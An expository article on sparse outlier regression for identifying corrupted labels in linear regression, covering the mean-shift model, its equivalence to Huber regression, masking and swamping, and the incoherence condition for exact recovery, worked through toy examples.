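# Detecting corrupted training points with sparse outlier regression: when the corrupted entries can be identified exactly

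## What does it mean to identify corrupted training points exactly?

Sparse outlier regression is a statistical method for finding wrong labels in the data used to fit a linear model. It gives each observation its own error term and penalises these terms so that most of them are zero. It then flags the observations with non-zero terms as possibly mislabelled. Statisticians developed the method in the 2000s to protect regression from outliers. Some machine-learning researchers have since used it for the narrower purpose of listing the bad observations, which they call debugging a training set.

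Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2021), in *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression*, explain why anyone would want that list with a story about film ratings. Company A runs a media platform and learns from its users how the features of a film relate to the rating it gets. Company B, a competitor that knows how A learns, hires some users to enter malicious ratings. A could switch to a robust method, one whose fit barely moves when a few ratings are false. But the hired users would go on rating. If A finds out who they are, it can shut them out, and for that it needs more than a model that withstands them. It needs names, and every wrong name is a genuine customer thrown off the platform. (A can also pay an expert to rate some films, which yields a small set of labels it can trust.)

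### One error term per observation

Suppose A has n ratings. Rating i has a row of p numbers, x_i, describing the film, and a label, y_i, which is the score. Linear regression fits coefficients β so that x_i'β is close to y_i. The ordinary least squares estimate is the β̂ that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, where the residual for rating i is y_i − x_i'β̂.

Looking for large residuals can miss false labels, because the regression is fitted to those labels too. How much a label affects its own fitted value depends on the observation's leverage h_i, the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix X(X'X)^(-1)X'. When label i changes by one unit, the fitted value at point i changes by h_i, so an error of size γ in the label contributes only (1 − h_i)γ to the residual.

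A toy data set, called the ten-point example from here on, shows how a corrupted point can have a smaller residual than the clean points. Ten clean points sit at x = ±1 with label 0, and one corrupted point sits at x = a with label γ. The model is a line through the origin whose true slope is 0. Least squares returns the slope aγ/(10 + a²). With γ = 11 and a = 1, the corrupted point has residual 10 and the clean residuals all have size 1, so the corrupted point is easy to spot. At a = 10, the corrupted point has leverage 10/11, and all eleven residuals have size 1. At a = 20, the clean residuals are twice as large in size as the corrupted one.

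The mean-shift model writes the errors down explicitly:

y = Xβ + γ + ε.

Here ε is ordinary noise, and γ has one entry per observation, which is non-zero only if the label is corrupted. The corrupted set T contains the t observations with non-zero entries in γ, and the clean set C contains the other n − t. The entries of γ can be any size, and an adversary may have chosen them.

Without some restriction the model is useless, because it has n + p unknowns and only n observations. Setting β = 0 and γ = y fits any data perfectly and accuses everybody whose label isn't zero. Sparse outlier regression therefore minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the |γ_i|, an l1 or "lasso" penalty, which favours solutions with few non-zero entries. (The β that comes out is the same as in a much older robust method, Huber's.)

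### What counts as success

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two standards. Subset recovery means that every flagged point is corrupted, though some corrupted points may be missed. Exact recovery means that the flagged set equals T. A third standard, signed recovery, also requires the direction of each error to be right, so that A learns whether a rater inflated or depressed scores.

Take five ratings with true errors γ = (0, 4, 0, −3, 0), so that T contains ratings 2 and 4. These are five possible outputs:

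| Estimated γ | Flagged | Subset | Exact | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | none | yes | no | no |
| (0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | yes | no | no |
| (0, 2.5, 0, 1, 0) | 2, 4 | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 2.5, 0, −1, 0) | 2, 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 2.5, 1, −1, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | no | no | no |

The first row shows a weakness of subset recovery, which a method that never flags anything always achieves. None of the standards requires accurate estimates of the error sizes. Estimating an error of 4 as 2.5 does no harm when the goal is only to list the corrupted points.

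Exact recovery is a stricter standard than the usual scores in the outlier literature. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, simulated data sets of 1,000 observations with 15 features and ten shifted labels. Their method caught all ten in 94 of 100 runs, much better than in the hardest cases they tried. It also flagged 0.7% of the clean points on average, so a typical successful run flagged about seven clean points along with the ten shifted ones. She and Owen accept that trade because a missed outlier can ruin the fit, while discarding a good point usually only reduces efficiency somewhat. That is sensible if the goal is a good fit, but the false flags would matter more to Company A.

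### Estimating β and identifying T are different problems

She and Owen point out that even someone who knew β perfectly would still flag some clean points and miss some corrupted ones, because the residuals of the two groups can overlap. With β known, the residual of a clean point is ε_i and that of a corrupted point is γ_i + ε_i. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and we flag every point whose residual exceeds 2.5 in absolute value, a common cutoff. About 12 of every 1,000 clean points will be flagged by chance, and a label with an error of 3 will be missed 31% of the time. Raising the cutoff flags fewer clean points but misses more corrupted ones.

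Exact identification gets harder as the dataset grows. The largest of n noise terms grows roughly like the square root of log n, so an error of fixed size that stands out among 50 ratings can be hidden by noise among 50 million. Only errors above a threshold that rises slowly with n can be identified exactly.

Conversely, β can be easy to estimate even when T cannot be identified. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, consider an adversary who may corrupt most of the labels but must choose the errors without seeing the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that Huber's method has a squared error in β of order p/(c²n), where c is the share of labels with at most small errors. With nine labels in ten corrupted, the estimate still converges, but it needs about a hundred times as much data as it would with clean labels.

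The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where the median of the ratios y_i/x_i is already a decent estimate of β. Each ratio equals β plus the label's error divided by x_i. Since the adversary could not see x_i, the sign of x_i is random relative to the error, and the bad ratios fall above β about as often as below. The median therefore stays near β, even though we never identify the bad labels. An adversary who sees the inputs can push all the bad ratios to the same side of β, and the estimate then fails if most labels are bad. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) restates the strongest version of this result, that consistent estimation is possible in principle even as the share of clean labels tends to zero.

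The simpler task of estimating a mean also doesn't require identifying the corrupted samples. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) let an adversary replace a constant share of the samples with shifted ones. With Gaussian noise, the error still goes to zero as the sample grows. Their algorithm compares candidate means using the Fourier transform of the whole sample, without classifying individual observations as corrupted or clean.

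Once the gross errors have been identified and removed, ordinary least squares on the remaining points estimates the coefficients β well. Identifying the set T of corrupted points is harder than estimating β, and a theorem showing that β is estimated accurately does not imply that T is identified exactly.

### Masking and swamping

The classical remedy for leverage is to delete a point, refit, and see how badly the new line predicts the deleted label. The externally studentized residual does this and divides by the standard error of the prediction:

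t_i = (y_i − x_i'β̂_(i)) / (σ̂_(i) √(1 + x_i'(X_(i)'X_(i))^(-1)x_i)),

where the subscript (i) means "computed without observation i" and σ̂ is the estimated noise level. Cook's distance, a relative, measures how far all the fitted values move when the point goes. For one bad point these checks work very well. In the ten-point example with a = 10 and γ = 11, deleting the corrupted point returns the slope to 0, and the point misses the line by the full 11.

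Suppose we add a second corrupted point in the same place with the same error. If we delete either one, the other keeps the slope at 1, so the fitted line misses the deleted point by 1 and its studentized residual is 0.69. If we delete a clean point instead, the line misses it by 1.05, and its studentized residual is 1.03 in absolute value. Both corrupted points therefore have smaller studentized residuals than all ten clean points. Adding the second corrupted point also reduces Cook's distance for the first from 100 to 0.45, below the common cutoff of 1.

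Corrupted points can make other corrupted points look clean, which is called masking. Clean points can also look corrupted, which is called swamping. Subset recovery requires that no clean point is flagged, whether because of swamping or noise. Exact recovery also requires that every corrupted point is flagged.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, prove a general version of this problem. As two neighbouring points move far out together, the sum of their individual effects on the slope tends to zero, whatever the effect of removing both. The researchers also simulated 1,000 points with a downward trend and ten more far to the right, which raise the overall slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Two methods that add up individual effects each picked a mixture of ordinary and outlying points, and deleting those points left the slope positive. *Most Influential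 Subset Selection* (2024) attributes such failures to scoring every point once, against the full data set.

Checking every group of points is infeasible. Huang and colleagues estimate that, at one second per fit, checking every group of 16 out of 16,500 points would take over 10^46 years. Deleting the single worst point, refitting and repeating found exactly the right ten points in their simulation, but this method fails on some contrived data sets. These limitations make it appealing to estimate all the error terms at once, though with an l1 penalty this approach is often still vulnerable to masking when the outliers have high leverage.

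### Where the idea comes from

The error terms are an old idea. In least squares, adding an indicator variable for one observation (1 for that observation, 0 for the rest) has the same effect as deleting the observation, as Lee, MacEachern and Jung (2012) recall in *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency*. The studentized residual is the t-statistic for that variable's coefficient. The mean-shift model adds all n indicators because we don't know in advance which ones to include.

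Two people took that step in 2006. McCann (2006), in *Robust Model Selection and Outlier Detection in Linear Regression*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, added one dummy variable per row. This turned outlier detection into variable selection, which the lasso and related methods could already do. McCann and the thesis supervisor, Roy Welsch, published a version as *Robust variable selection using least angle regression and elemental set sampling* (2007). Gannaz (2006), in *Robust Estimation and Wavelet Thresholding in Partial Linear Models*, came to the idea from signal processing. There the sparse extra terms were the wavelet coefficients of an unknown curve, so the "outliers" were part of the signal. Gannaz also showed the link to Huber's method.

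She and Owen then tried the l1 version on the standard test data for outlier detection, found that it hardly ever worked, and replaced the penalty. The theory of exact recovery came from face recognition, where researchers had been studying sparse errors of unlimited size, such as when a scarf or glasses corrupt some pixels of a picture and leave the others unchanged. Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Robust Lasso with missing and grossly corrupted observations*, penalised both β and the errors, named this method the extended lasso, and proved signed recovery of both for Gaussian inputs.

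The word "debugging" comes from a separate line of work, which uses new, clean data to find errors in a training set. Cadamuro and colleagues proposed one such method. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) looked for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model agree with a few verified items. Zhang, Zhu and Loh combined the two approaches by adding verified data to the lasso and asking when the flagged set equals T. The mean-shift model is still used for other problems too. *Transfer Learning in Regression with Influential Points* (2025) builds on it, and *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) applies it to time series.

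### What the results assume

The results in the following sections assume, among other things, that the true relation between inputs and labels is linear. If it is curved, correct labels can have large residuals, and the method may flag them as corrupted.

The corrupted points are assumed to be few. Methods that treat whole observations as good or bad usually require at least half of them to be clean, as Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026) explain in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*. If fewer are clean, a different line could fit more of the points than the true one does. Some results allow more than half of the points to be corrupted, but only by restricting how the errors relate to the inputs.

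One assumption is that only the labels contain errors and the recorded inputs are correct. This assumption is stronger than it may seem. Centofanti and colleagues calculate that in a table with 100 inputs and two labels per row, if 1% of all entries are wrong at random, about 64% of the rows contain at least one wrong entry.

Unless β is sparse and has its own penalty, there are more observations than features and X'X is invertible. The noise is independent of the inputs, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The analyst does not know β, γ, T, t or the noise level, so choosing λ is a separate problem.

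## How does a regression with one error term per observation flag points?

Sparse outlier regression picks β and γ together, as the pair that minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ − γ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

The first term is the squared error left after subtracting the fitted values and the error terms. The coefficients β are not penalized.

Without the penalty, suitable error terms would make any β fit perfectly. When λ is positive, attributing an error of size 4 to a label adds 4λ to the objective, so two explanations that fit the data equally well can have different objective values.

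The ten-point example shows how this settles the matter. Put the corrupted point at x = 5 with an error of 24, and leave the ten clean points at x = ±1 with label 0. Let λ be 1/11 and multiply the whole objective by n = 11, so that each unit of estimated error costs 1. Here are four candidate explanations:

| Explanation | Slope | Estimated errors | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
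| No label is wrong | 3.43 | none | 82.3 | 0 | 82.3 |
| The ten clean labels are wrong | 4.8 | ten of size 4.8 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| The truth | 0 | one of 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| The minimum | 0.5 | one of 20.5 | 1.75 | 20.5 | 22.25 |

The second and third rows both fit all eleven labels perfectly, so least squares can't distinguish them. The penalty can, because it is smaller for one error of 24 than for ten errors of 4.8. The true solution still doesn't quite minimize the combined squared error and penalty. Tilting the line slightly towards the bad label makes the fit a little worse but lowers the penalty by 3.5, so the method flags the right point but underestimates its error.

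### Alternating between the line and the errors

We can easily solve for either β or γ if we know the other. If we know γ, ordinary least squares on the corrected labels y − γ gives the best β. If we know β, we can treat each observation separately, because γ_i is subtracted only from its own residual r_i = y_i − x_i'β.

Suppose r_i is positive. Raising γ_i from zero by a small amount δ lowers the squared-error term by about r_iδ/n and raises the penalty by λδ. This pays only if r_i is larger than nλ, and it goes on paying until the part of the residual that γ_i has not absorbed is down to nλ. Writing k for nλ, the best γ_i is therefore

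- r_i − k if r_i > k,
- 0 if |r_i| ≤ k,
- r_i + k if r_i < −k.

This rule is called soft-thresholding, and k is the flagging threshold. (Anyone comparing papers should watch the factor n. She and Owen do not divide the squared error by n, so their λ is the k used here. In the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, the formulas for soft-thresholding and for Huber's loss print λ in places where they need k.)

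The estimated errors can be exactly zero because |γ_i| has a corner at zero. A squared penalty has no corner, so it doesn't single out any points. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) shows that the estimated error is then r_i/(1 + λ), which is non-zero for every point that isn't exactly on the line. The resulting loss is the squared loss times a constant, so on a single data set the estimate of β is the same as in ordinary least squares.

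She and Owen's algorithm alternates between the two halves:

1. Start with γ = 0.
2. Regress y − γ on X to get β.
3. Compute the residuals y − Xβ from the original labels.
4. Soft-threshold them at k to get a new γ, and return to step 2 until γ stops changing.

Neither update can increase the objective. Since the objective is jointly convex in β and γ, the algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, and the starting point matters little. The algorithm also takes little computation, because the matrix X needs to be factorised only once. She and Owen timed a variant with a different thresholding rule against iteratively reweighted least squares, the usual way to compute robust fits. With 1,000 observations, their variant needed two or three times as many passes but finished in about a tenth of the time.

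On the ten-point example the algorithm goes through these stages:

| Fit | Slope | Size of clean residuals | Corrupted residual | Points above k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 6.86 | 11 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 7.57 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 13.29 | 11 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.00 | 1 |
| 19 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 19.71 | 1 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21.50 | 1 |

The first fit is ordinary least squares, and thresholding its residuals flags every point, so stopping early would wrongly flag the ten clean points. The slope then falls by 1/7 per pass until the 18th fit, when the clean points' residuals drop to the threshold. After that, only the corrupted point has a nonzero error term, and each pass multiplies the slope's remaining distance to 0.5 by that point's leverage, 5/7.

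She and Owen give each observation its own threshold, proportional to √(1 − h_i), because least squares residuals vary less at points with high leverage. Zhang and colleagues use a single k for all points, and so do the calculations here.

### Removing β leaves a lasso

Since the best β for any given γ has an explicit formula, we can substitute it and be left with a problem in γ alone. Let H be X(X'X)^(-1)X', the matrix with the leverages on its diagonal. Multiplying a vector by H gives its least squares fit, and multiplying by I − H gives the residuals. Whatever γ is, least squares fits the H part of y − γ exactly, so only the other part contributes to the squared error. The problem becomes to minimise

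(1/2n)‖(I − H)y − (I − H)γ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this has the same solution for γ as the original problem (their Proposition 1, which also allows for a trusted pool).

It is also an ordinary lasso. Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996 for linear regression, where it adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the squared error. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes it as a method of both shrinkage and variable selection, because it pulls coefficients towards zero and sets some of them to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model. In our problem the features are the observations, and selecting one means flagging it.

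The response in this lasso, (I − H)y, is the vector of ordinary least squares residuals. Column i of the design matrix I − H gives the effect of a one-unit error in label i, which changes residual i by 1 − h_i and every other residual j by −H_ji. In the ten-point example, a one-unit error at x = 5 changes the corrupted point's residual by 0.29 and each clean residual by 0.14 in size. The actual residuals are 6.86 and 3.43, exactly 24 times that pattern. The lasso fits all the residuals at once with a few such patterns, whereas inspecting residuals one at a time ignores each error's effect on the other points.

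Because (I − H)X = 0, the response equals (I − H)(γ + ε) whatever the true coefficients β are, where γ and ε are the true errors and noise. The flagged points therefore depend on the inputs, the errors, the noise and λ, but not on β, so we can set the true slope to 0 in the example without losing generality.

She and Owen show that the reduced problem amounts to n − p equations in n unknowns, so some errors do not affect the residuals. If every label is wrong by exactly twice its input, the data look like clean data with a slope that is 2 higher. No choice of penalty can reveal these errors, which is one reason the theory has to assume that most labels are correct.

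The reduction to a problem in γ alone also lets researchers use existing lasso theory and software. Statisticians had already worked out when the lasso selects the right features, and Zhang and colleagues adapt those results to study when it selects the right observations. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014), which applies the method to pairwise comparisons, points out that standard lasso packages such as glmnet don't solve the joint problem directly, while the problem in γ alone is a standard lasso. The extended lasso, which penalises β too, doesn't need the reduction. *Out-of-sample error estimate for robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2020) attaches a scaled identity matrix to X, adding one column per observation, and any lasso solver can then solve the problem.

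### Removing γ leaves Huber's loss

We could equally well eliminate γ and keep β. Multiply the objective by n again, so that observation i contributes ½(r_i − γ_i)² + k|γ_i|, and insert the soft-thresholding rule. If |r_i| ≤ k, then γ_i is zero and the contribution is ½r_i². If |r_i| > k, the unabsorbed part of the residual is k in size and |γ_i| is |r_i| − k, so the contribution is

½k² + k(|r_i| − k) = k|r_i| − ½k².

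Peter Huber proposed this loss function in 1964 for robust estimation. It is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Sparse outlier regression therefore gives the same β as Huber regression with threshold k. She and Owen extended Gannaz's version of this result to the case where we estimate the noise level along with β. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* extends the result to regressions that combine several data sets.

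The equivalence makes the method look less novel, because flagging the points with non-zero γ_i is the same as running Huber regression and flagging every point on the linear part of the loss, where the residual exceeds k in absolute value. The error terms give no further information about which labels are wrong, but they put the problem in lasso form. They also leave only one parameter to choose, as She and Owen stress, whereas users of robust regression normally choose two, one for the loss and one as the cutoff for calling a residual an outlier.

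The single parameter k affects both the estimate of β and which points are flagged. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) uses an objective of this form to learn the equations of a system that an adversary sometimes disturbs, and it describes what happens at the extremes of k. When k is very large, no residual exceeds the threshold, and the fit is ordinary least squares. As k shrinks towards zero, the fit approaches the line that minimises the sum of absolute residuals. That line can estimate β well, but it usually passes through only about p of the points, so if the labels are noisy, a tiny k flags nearly all the others.

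### A pull with a cap

At the least squares solution, the residuals satisfy Σ r_i x_i = 0. It is as if each point pulls the line towards its own label with a force equal to its residual, x_i determines the leverage of that force, and the line settles where the pulls balance. A label that is wrong by 1,000 can pull a thousand times harder than one that is wrong by 1.

For Huber's loss the balance is the same except that no force can exceed k. Unflagged points pull with force r_i, as before. Flagged points pull with force k, however large their errors. Solving the balance for β gives

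β̂ = β̂_U + k (X_U'X_U)^(-1) Σ s_i x_i,

where U is the set of unflagged points, β̂_U is the ordinary least squares estimate from those points alone, and the sum runs over the flagged points, with s_i equal to 1 or −1 depending on the sign of the residual. (The unflagged points must be able to determine β on their own.) The flagged points push the estimate away from β̂_U by an amount that depends on their inputs and signs. The sizes of their errors do not appear in the formula.

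To use it, we guess which points are flagged and then check the guess. In the ten-point example, suppose only the corrupted point is flagged. The clean points alone give slope 0, and their squared inputs add up to 10. The corrupted point pulls with force 1 at x = 5, which moves the slope by 5/10 = 0.5. The clean residuals are then 0.5 in size, below the threshold, so the clean points stay unflagged. The corrupted point lies 24 − 2.5 = 21.5 above the line, over the threshold, so it is flagged. The guess was right, so the method achieves exact recovery.

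If the error were 24,000, the slope would still be 0.5. Ordinary least squares would give 3,429.

Huber regression has some of the same benefit on real data. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) uses a greedy search to find small sets of observations whose removal would change a fitted model. Across its data sets, which had heavy-tailed responses, the search had to remove considerably more observations under Huber's loss than under least squares. But this advantage depends on heavy tails or extreme outliers. Without them, few residuals reach the cap, and Huber regression may be no more robust than least squares.

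### The estimated error is too small

Soft-thresholding subtracts k from the residual, so the estimated error in the example is 21.5 − 1 = 20.5. The true error is 24. Of the missing 3.5, the threshold accounts for 1, and the tilt of the line accounts for the other 2.5, since a slope of 0.5 raises the line by that much at x = 5. With an error of 24,000 the estimate would be 23,996.5, so the bias stays at 3.5 and soon becomes negligible in relative terms. (In general it depends on the noise, the threshold and the inputs of all the flagged points.)

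The bias also affects β. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) describes the final estimate as least squares on the labels minus the estimated errors. In the example, this subtraction changes the bad label from 24 to 3.5, while the correct label is 0. The point stays in the regression with the label 3.5, which is why the slope is 0.5.

More data of the same kind would not help. If we copied all eleven points a hundred times, we would have a hundred capped pulls against a thousand clean points, and with k still at 1 the slope would again be 0.5. Kim and Lavaei saw a similar bias in a simulated system with three variables, where an attack hit about 40% of the time steps, there was no other noise, and the threshold was 0.1. After about 100 steps, minimising absolute residuals recovered the system exactly. Huber's loss did far better than least squares, but its error levelled off at a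 constant. Their theorem bounds that error by a multiple of the threshold.

When the flagged set is right, dropping the flagged points and running ordinary least squares on the rest removes the bias. In the example, this gives a slope of 0 and an error of 24. Hard thresholding, which leaves residuals above the cutoff unshrunk, avoids the bias within the algorithm but makes the problem nonconvex.

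Neither remedy helps if the capped pulls have already tilted the line so far that clean points cross the threshold, which can happen despite the cap. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* that Huber's loss limits the residual but not the input that multiplies it. A flagged point at x = 5 moves the slope five times as far as one at x = 1, and the method doesn't limit how large x can be.

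## When are all the flagged points truly corrupted?

The cap on each pull takes no account of where the corrupted point sits. In the ten-point example, keep the error at 24 and the threshold at 1, and slide the corrupted point outwards from x = 5:

| Position a | Slope | Size of clean residuals | Corrupted residual | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21.50 | the corrupted point |
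| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 15.90 | the corrupted point |
| 11 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.91 | the ten clean points |
| 12 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.83 | the ten clean points |

The result reverses between a = 9 and a = 11. At a = 12, the method flags all ten correct labels and misses the wrong one. A bigger error wouldn't help, because the corrupted point's residual stays at 0.83 for any error above about 13.

The switch happens because the wrong explanation comes to have the smaller penalty. At a = 12, one error of 24 at the corrupted point fits the data perfectly, with a penalty of 24. A line with slope 2 and ten errors of size 2 at the clean points also fits perfectly, with a penalty of only 20. For any a in this example, the wrong explanation's penalty is 10/a times the right one's, so it is smaller once a exceeds 10. For general data, the incoherence number α takes the place of a/10.

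### The theorem

Write P for I − H, the matrix that turns labels into least squares residuals. Let P_TT be the block of P whose rows and columns both belong to corrupted points, and P_CT the block with clean rows and corrupted columns. Zhang and colleagues prove that sparse outlier regression achieves subset recovery under three conditions (this is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 1 in the journal version):

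1. The smallest eigenvalue of P_TT is positive.
2. In every row of P_CT P_TT^(-1), the absolute values add up to at most α, for some α below 1.
3. The threshold k is at least 2e_max/(1 − α), where e_max is the largest absolute residual of any clean point when we fit least squares to the clean points alone.

The solution is then unique and flags only corrupted points. It also estimates every error to within a known bound, which decides how large an error must be for the method to find it. (The paper writes e_max as a long product of projections, which reduces to these residuals.)

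The theorem holds for fixed inputs and fixed noise, so it involves no probabilities. The distribution of the noise matters only because it determines how large e_max is likely to be. In the ten-point example with a = 5, α is 0.5. If we add noise to the labels and e_max is 0.2, any threshold of at least 0.8 is safe. With a = 9 and the same noise, the theorem requires a threshold of at least 4.

The eigenvalue condition excludes errors that no method could detect. It fails exactly when some pattern of errors on T matches a linear function of the inputs that is zero at every clean point. Suppose one of Company A's features marks documentaries, and only the hired users have rated any. If they all add two points to every documentary, their ratings look just like honest ones from people who enjoy documentaries.

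Zhang and colleagues show that the eigenvalue condition holds whenever X_C'X_C is invertible, that is, whenever the clean points could determine β by themselves. The converse also holds if X'X is invertible. They bound the smallest eigenvalue of P_TT from below by l/(l + u), where l is the smallest eigenvalue of X_C'X_C and u is the largest eigenvalue of X_T'X_T. In the ten-point example this bound is exact and equals 10/(10 + a²), which is one minus the leverage of the corrupted point. At a = 12 it is 0.065, which is still positive, so the eigenvalue condition holds and the method fails only because α is too large.

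### Solving as if T were known

The proof uses a device called the primal-dual witness, which comes from work on the ordinary lasso by Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming*. We cheat by pretending to know T, solve the easier problem that results, and then check whether the answer also solves the real problem:

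1. Fix the error terms of all clean points at zero.
2. Minimise the objective over β and the error terms of the corrupted points. For each corrupted point, let z_i be the part of its residual that the error term leaves unabsorbed, divided by k. Soft-thresholding makes z_i equal to 1 or −1 if the error term is non-zero, and leaves it between −1 and 1 otherwise.
3. For each clean point, let z_j be its residual divided by k, and check that z_j lies strictly between −1 and 1.

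If the check succeeds, the clean points' error terms stay at zero even when we no longer fix them there, because soft-thresholding keeps an error term at zero while the residual is below k. The objective is convex, so the answer from step 2 is a global minimum of the original problem. The strict inequality in step 3 and the eigenvalue condition together make this minimum unique.

For signed recovery, Wainwright adds a fourth step, which checks that every corrupted point has a non-zero error term with the right sign. He shows that the lasso recovers the signed set if all four steps succeed, and does not if either step 3 or step 4 fails. The procedure needs T as an input, so it can't be used to find T in practice and is useful only in proofs.

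It remains to show that the theorem's conditions make step 3 succeed. Let γ̂_T be the estimated errors from step 2 and γ_T the true ones. In the lasso for γ alone, the conditions for a minimum are

P_TT(γ̂_T − γ_T) − (Pε)_T + k z_T = 0,

P_CT(γ̂_T − γ_T) − (Pε)_C + k z_C = 0.

The eigenvalue condition lets us invert P_TT and solve the first equation for γ̂_T − γ_T. Substituting the result into the second gives

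z_C = P_CT P_TT^(-1) z_T + e/k,

where e holds the clean points' residuals from the fit to the clean points alone. The entries of z_T are all between −1 and 1, so the first term on the right is at most α in absolute value. The second is at most e_max/k, and the third condition of the theorem keeps that below (1 − α)/2. The total is therefore at most (1 + α)/2, which is less than 1. (The preprint's proof drops the factor of 2 when it repeats the condition on the threshold, although its next line relies on it.)

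In the ten-point example, step 2 gives a slope of a/10 as long as the error is large enough for the corrupted point to cross the threshold. At a = 5, the clean residuals are 0.5, half the threshold, so the check succeeds. At a = 12, they are 1.2, which is above the threshold, so the check fails. If we then let the clean points' error terms be nonzero, the solution becomes the one in the last row of the table above.

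### From projections to inputs

The second condition is hard to interpret as written, because both blocks of P involve all the inputs, clean and corrupted, and the condition uses the inverse of one of them. Zhang and colleagues simplify the product in an appendix to a form that is much easier to read.

Write S for X_C'X_C. Then X'X = S + X_T'X_T, and the two blocks are

P_CT = −X_C(S + X_T'X_T)^(-1)X_T',

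P_TT = I − X_T(S + X_T'X_T)^(-1)X_T'.

The Woodbury formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after adding a second matrix to it, gives the inverse of the second block:

P_TT^(-1) = I + X_T S^(-1) X_T'.

Now multiply. The factor X_T'(I + X_T S^(-1)X_T') equals (S + X_T'X_T)S^(-1)X_T', and its first bracket cancels the inverse in P_CT. What is left is

P_CT P_TT^(-1) = −X_C(X_C'X_C)^(-1)X_T'.

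The incoherence number is therefore

α = the largest, over clean points j, of Σ |x_j'(X_C'X_C)^(-1)x_i|,

where the sum runs over the corrupted points i.

The balance of pulls leads to the same formula without any lasso theory. Suppose the method flags no clean points. Each corrupted point then pulls with force k z_i, and together these pulls move the coefficients from β̂_C, the least squares fit to the clean points, to

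β̂ = β̂_C + k(X_C'X_C)^(-1) Σ z_i x_i.

The residual of clean point j is then

r_j = e_j − k Σ z_i x_j'(X_C'X_C)^(-1)x_i.

If all the corrupted points pull the line away from point j's label, their pulls add up to Σ |x_j'(X_C'X_C)^(-1)x_i|, measured in units of k. So α is the furthest the corrupted points can move the line at any clean point, in the same units. When α is below 1, the corrupted points alone can't push a clean residual over the threshold, and the remaining 1 − α is the margin for noise.

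The threshold k cancels out of α because it is also the cap on the pulls. Halving k makes it easier for a clean point to cross the threshold, but it also halves the pulls on the line. α doesn't depend on the sizes of the errors either. It depends only on the inputs, and any invertible linear change of features, such as a change of units, leaves it the same.

Copying every point a hundred times leaves α unchanged, as it left the slope unchanged in the earlier example. Copying only the clean points would divide α by a hundred.

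Company A can't compute α from its ratings, because it would need to know which of them are false. But it can compute what α would be if observation i were the only corrupted one. In that case, α is the largest |H_ji|/(1 − h_i) over the other observations j, and the matrix H depends only on the inputs. The squared entries in row i of H add up to h_i, so α is at most √(h_i/(1 − h_i)). A single corrupted point with leverage below one half therefore always satisfies the incoherence condition.

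That bound can be very conservative. In the ten-point example, the corrupted point reaches a leverage of one half at a = 3.2 but does no harm until a = 10.

### What α looks like in particular designs

The simplest model has only an intercept, so that we are estimating an average rating and every x_i equals 1. Then X_C'X_C is n − t, every term in the sum is 1/(n − t), and

α = t/(n − t).

This is below 1 exactly when fewer than half of the points are corrupted. Take ten clean labels at 0 and four false ones at 100, again with k = 1. The four capped pulls move the estimate to 0.4, so the method flags only the false labels. With twelve false labels instead of four, the estimate is 99.2 and the method flags the ten clean ones, because it cannot detect that the majority is wrong.

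With a slope, whether all the flagged points are truly corrupted no longer depends only on the corrupted share. In the ten-point example, X_C'X_C is 10, every clean input has size 1, and α = |a|/10. One corrupted point in eleven can reverse the result if it lies beyond x = 10. Such high-leverage outliers are a large part of why the l1 version did so badly on the standard test data that She and Owen tried.

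Because α is a maximum over the clean points, a single clean point can make the condition fail. With the corrupted point at a = 8, α is 0.8. Adding one more clean point at x = 4, with the correct label 0, makes the slope harder to shift, since X_C'X_C rises from 10 to 26. But a change in slope moves the line four times as far at x = 4 as at x = 1. At the new point the sum is 4 × 8/26 = 1.23, so α is now above 1. The fitted slope is 0.4, and the method flags both the corrupted point and the new clean one, whose residual is 1.6. The other ten clean points have residuals of 0.4. At Company A, the method could wrongly flag a genuine customer with unusual viewing habits who rates the same kind of film as the hired users.

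Zhang and colleagues also work out an orthogonal design, in which clean and corrupted points meet in pairs. There are p perpendicular directions, and each contains one clean point, at distance |f_i| from the origin. In t of these directions there is also a corrupted point, at distance |r_i|. A pull in one direction doesn't affect the fit in any other, so the sum for each clean point has at most one term, and

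α = the largest |r_i/f_i|.

Each corrupted point must be closer to the origin than the clean point it is paired with. The paper's main text reverses this condition in an example that gives α < 1 when the corrupted point outweighs the clean one. Proposition 17 in the appendix proves the correct version.

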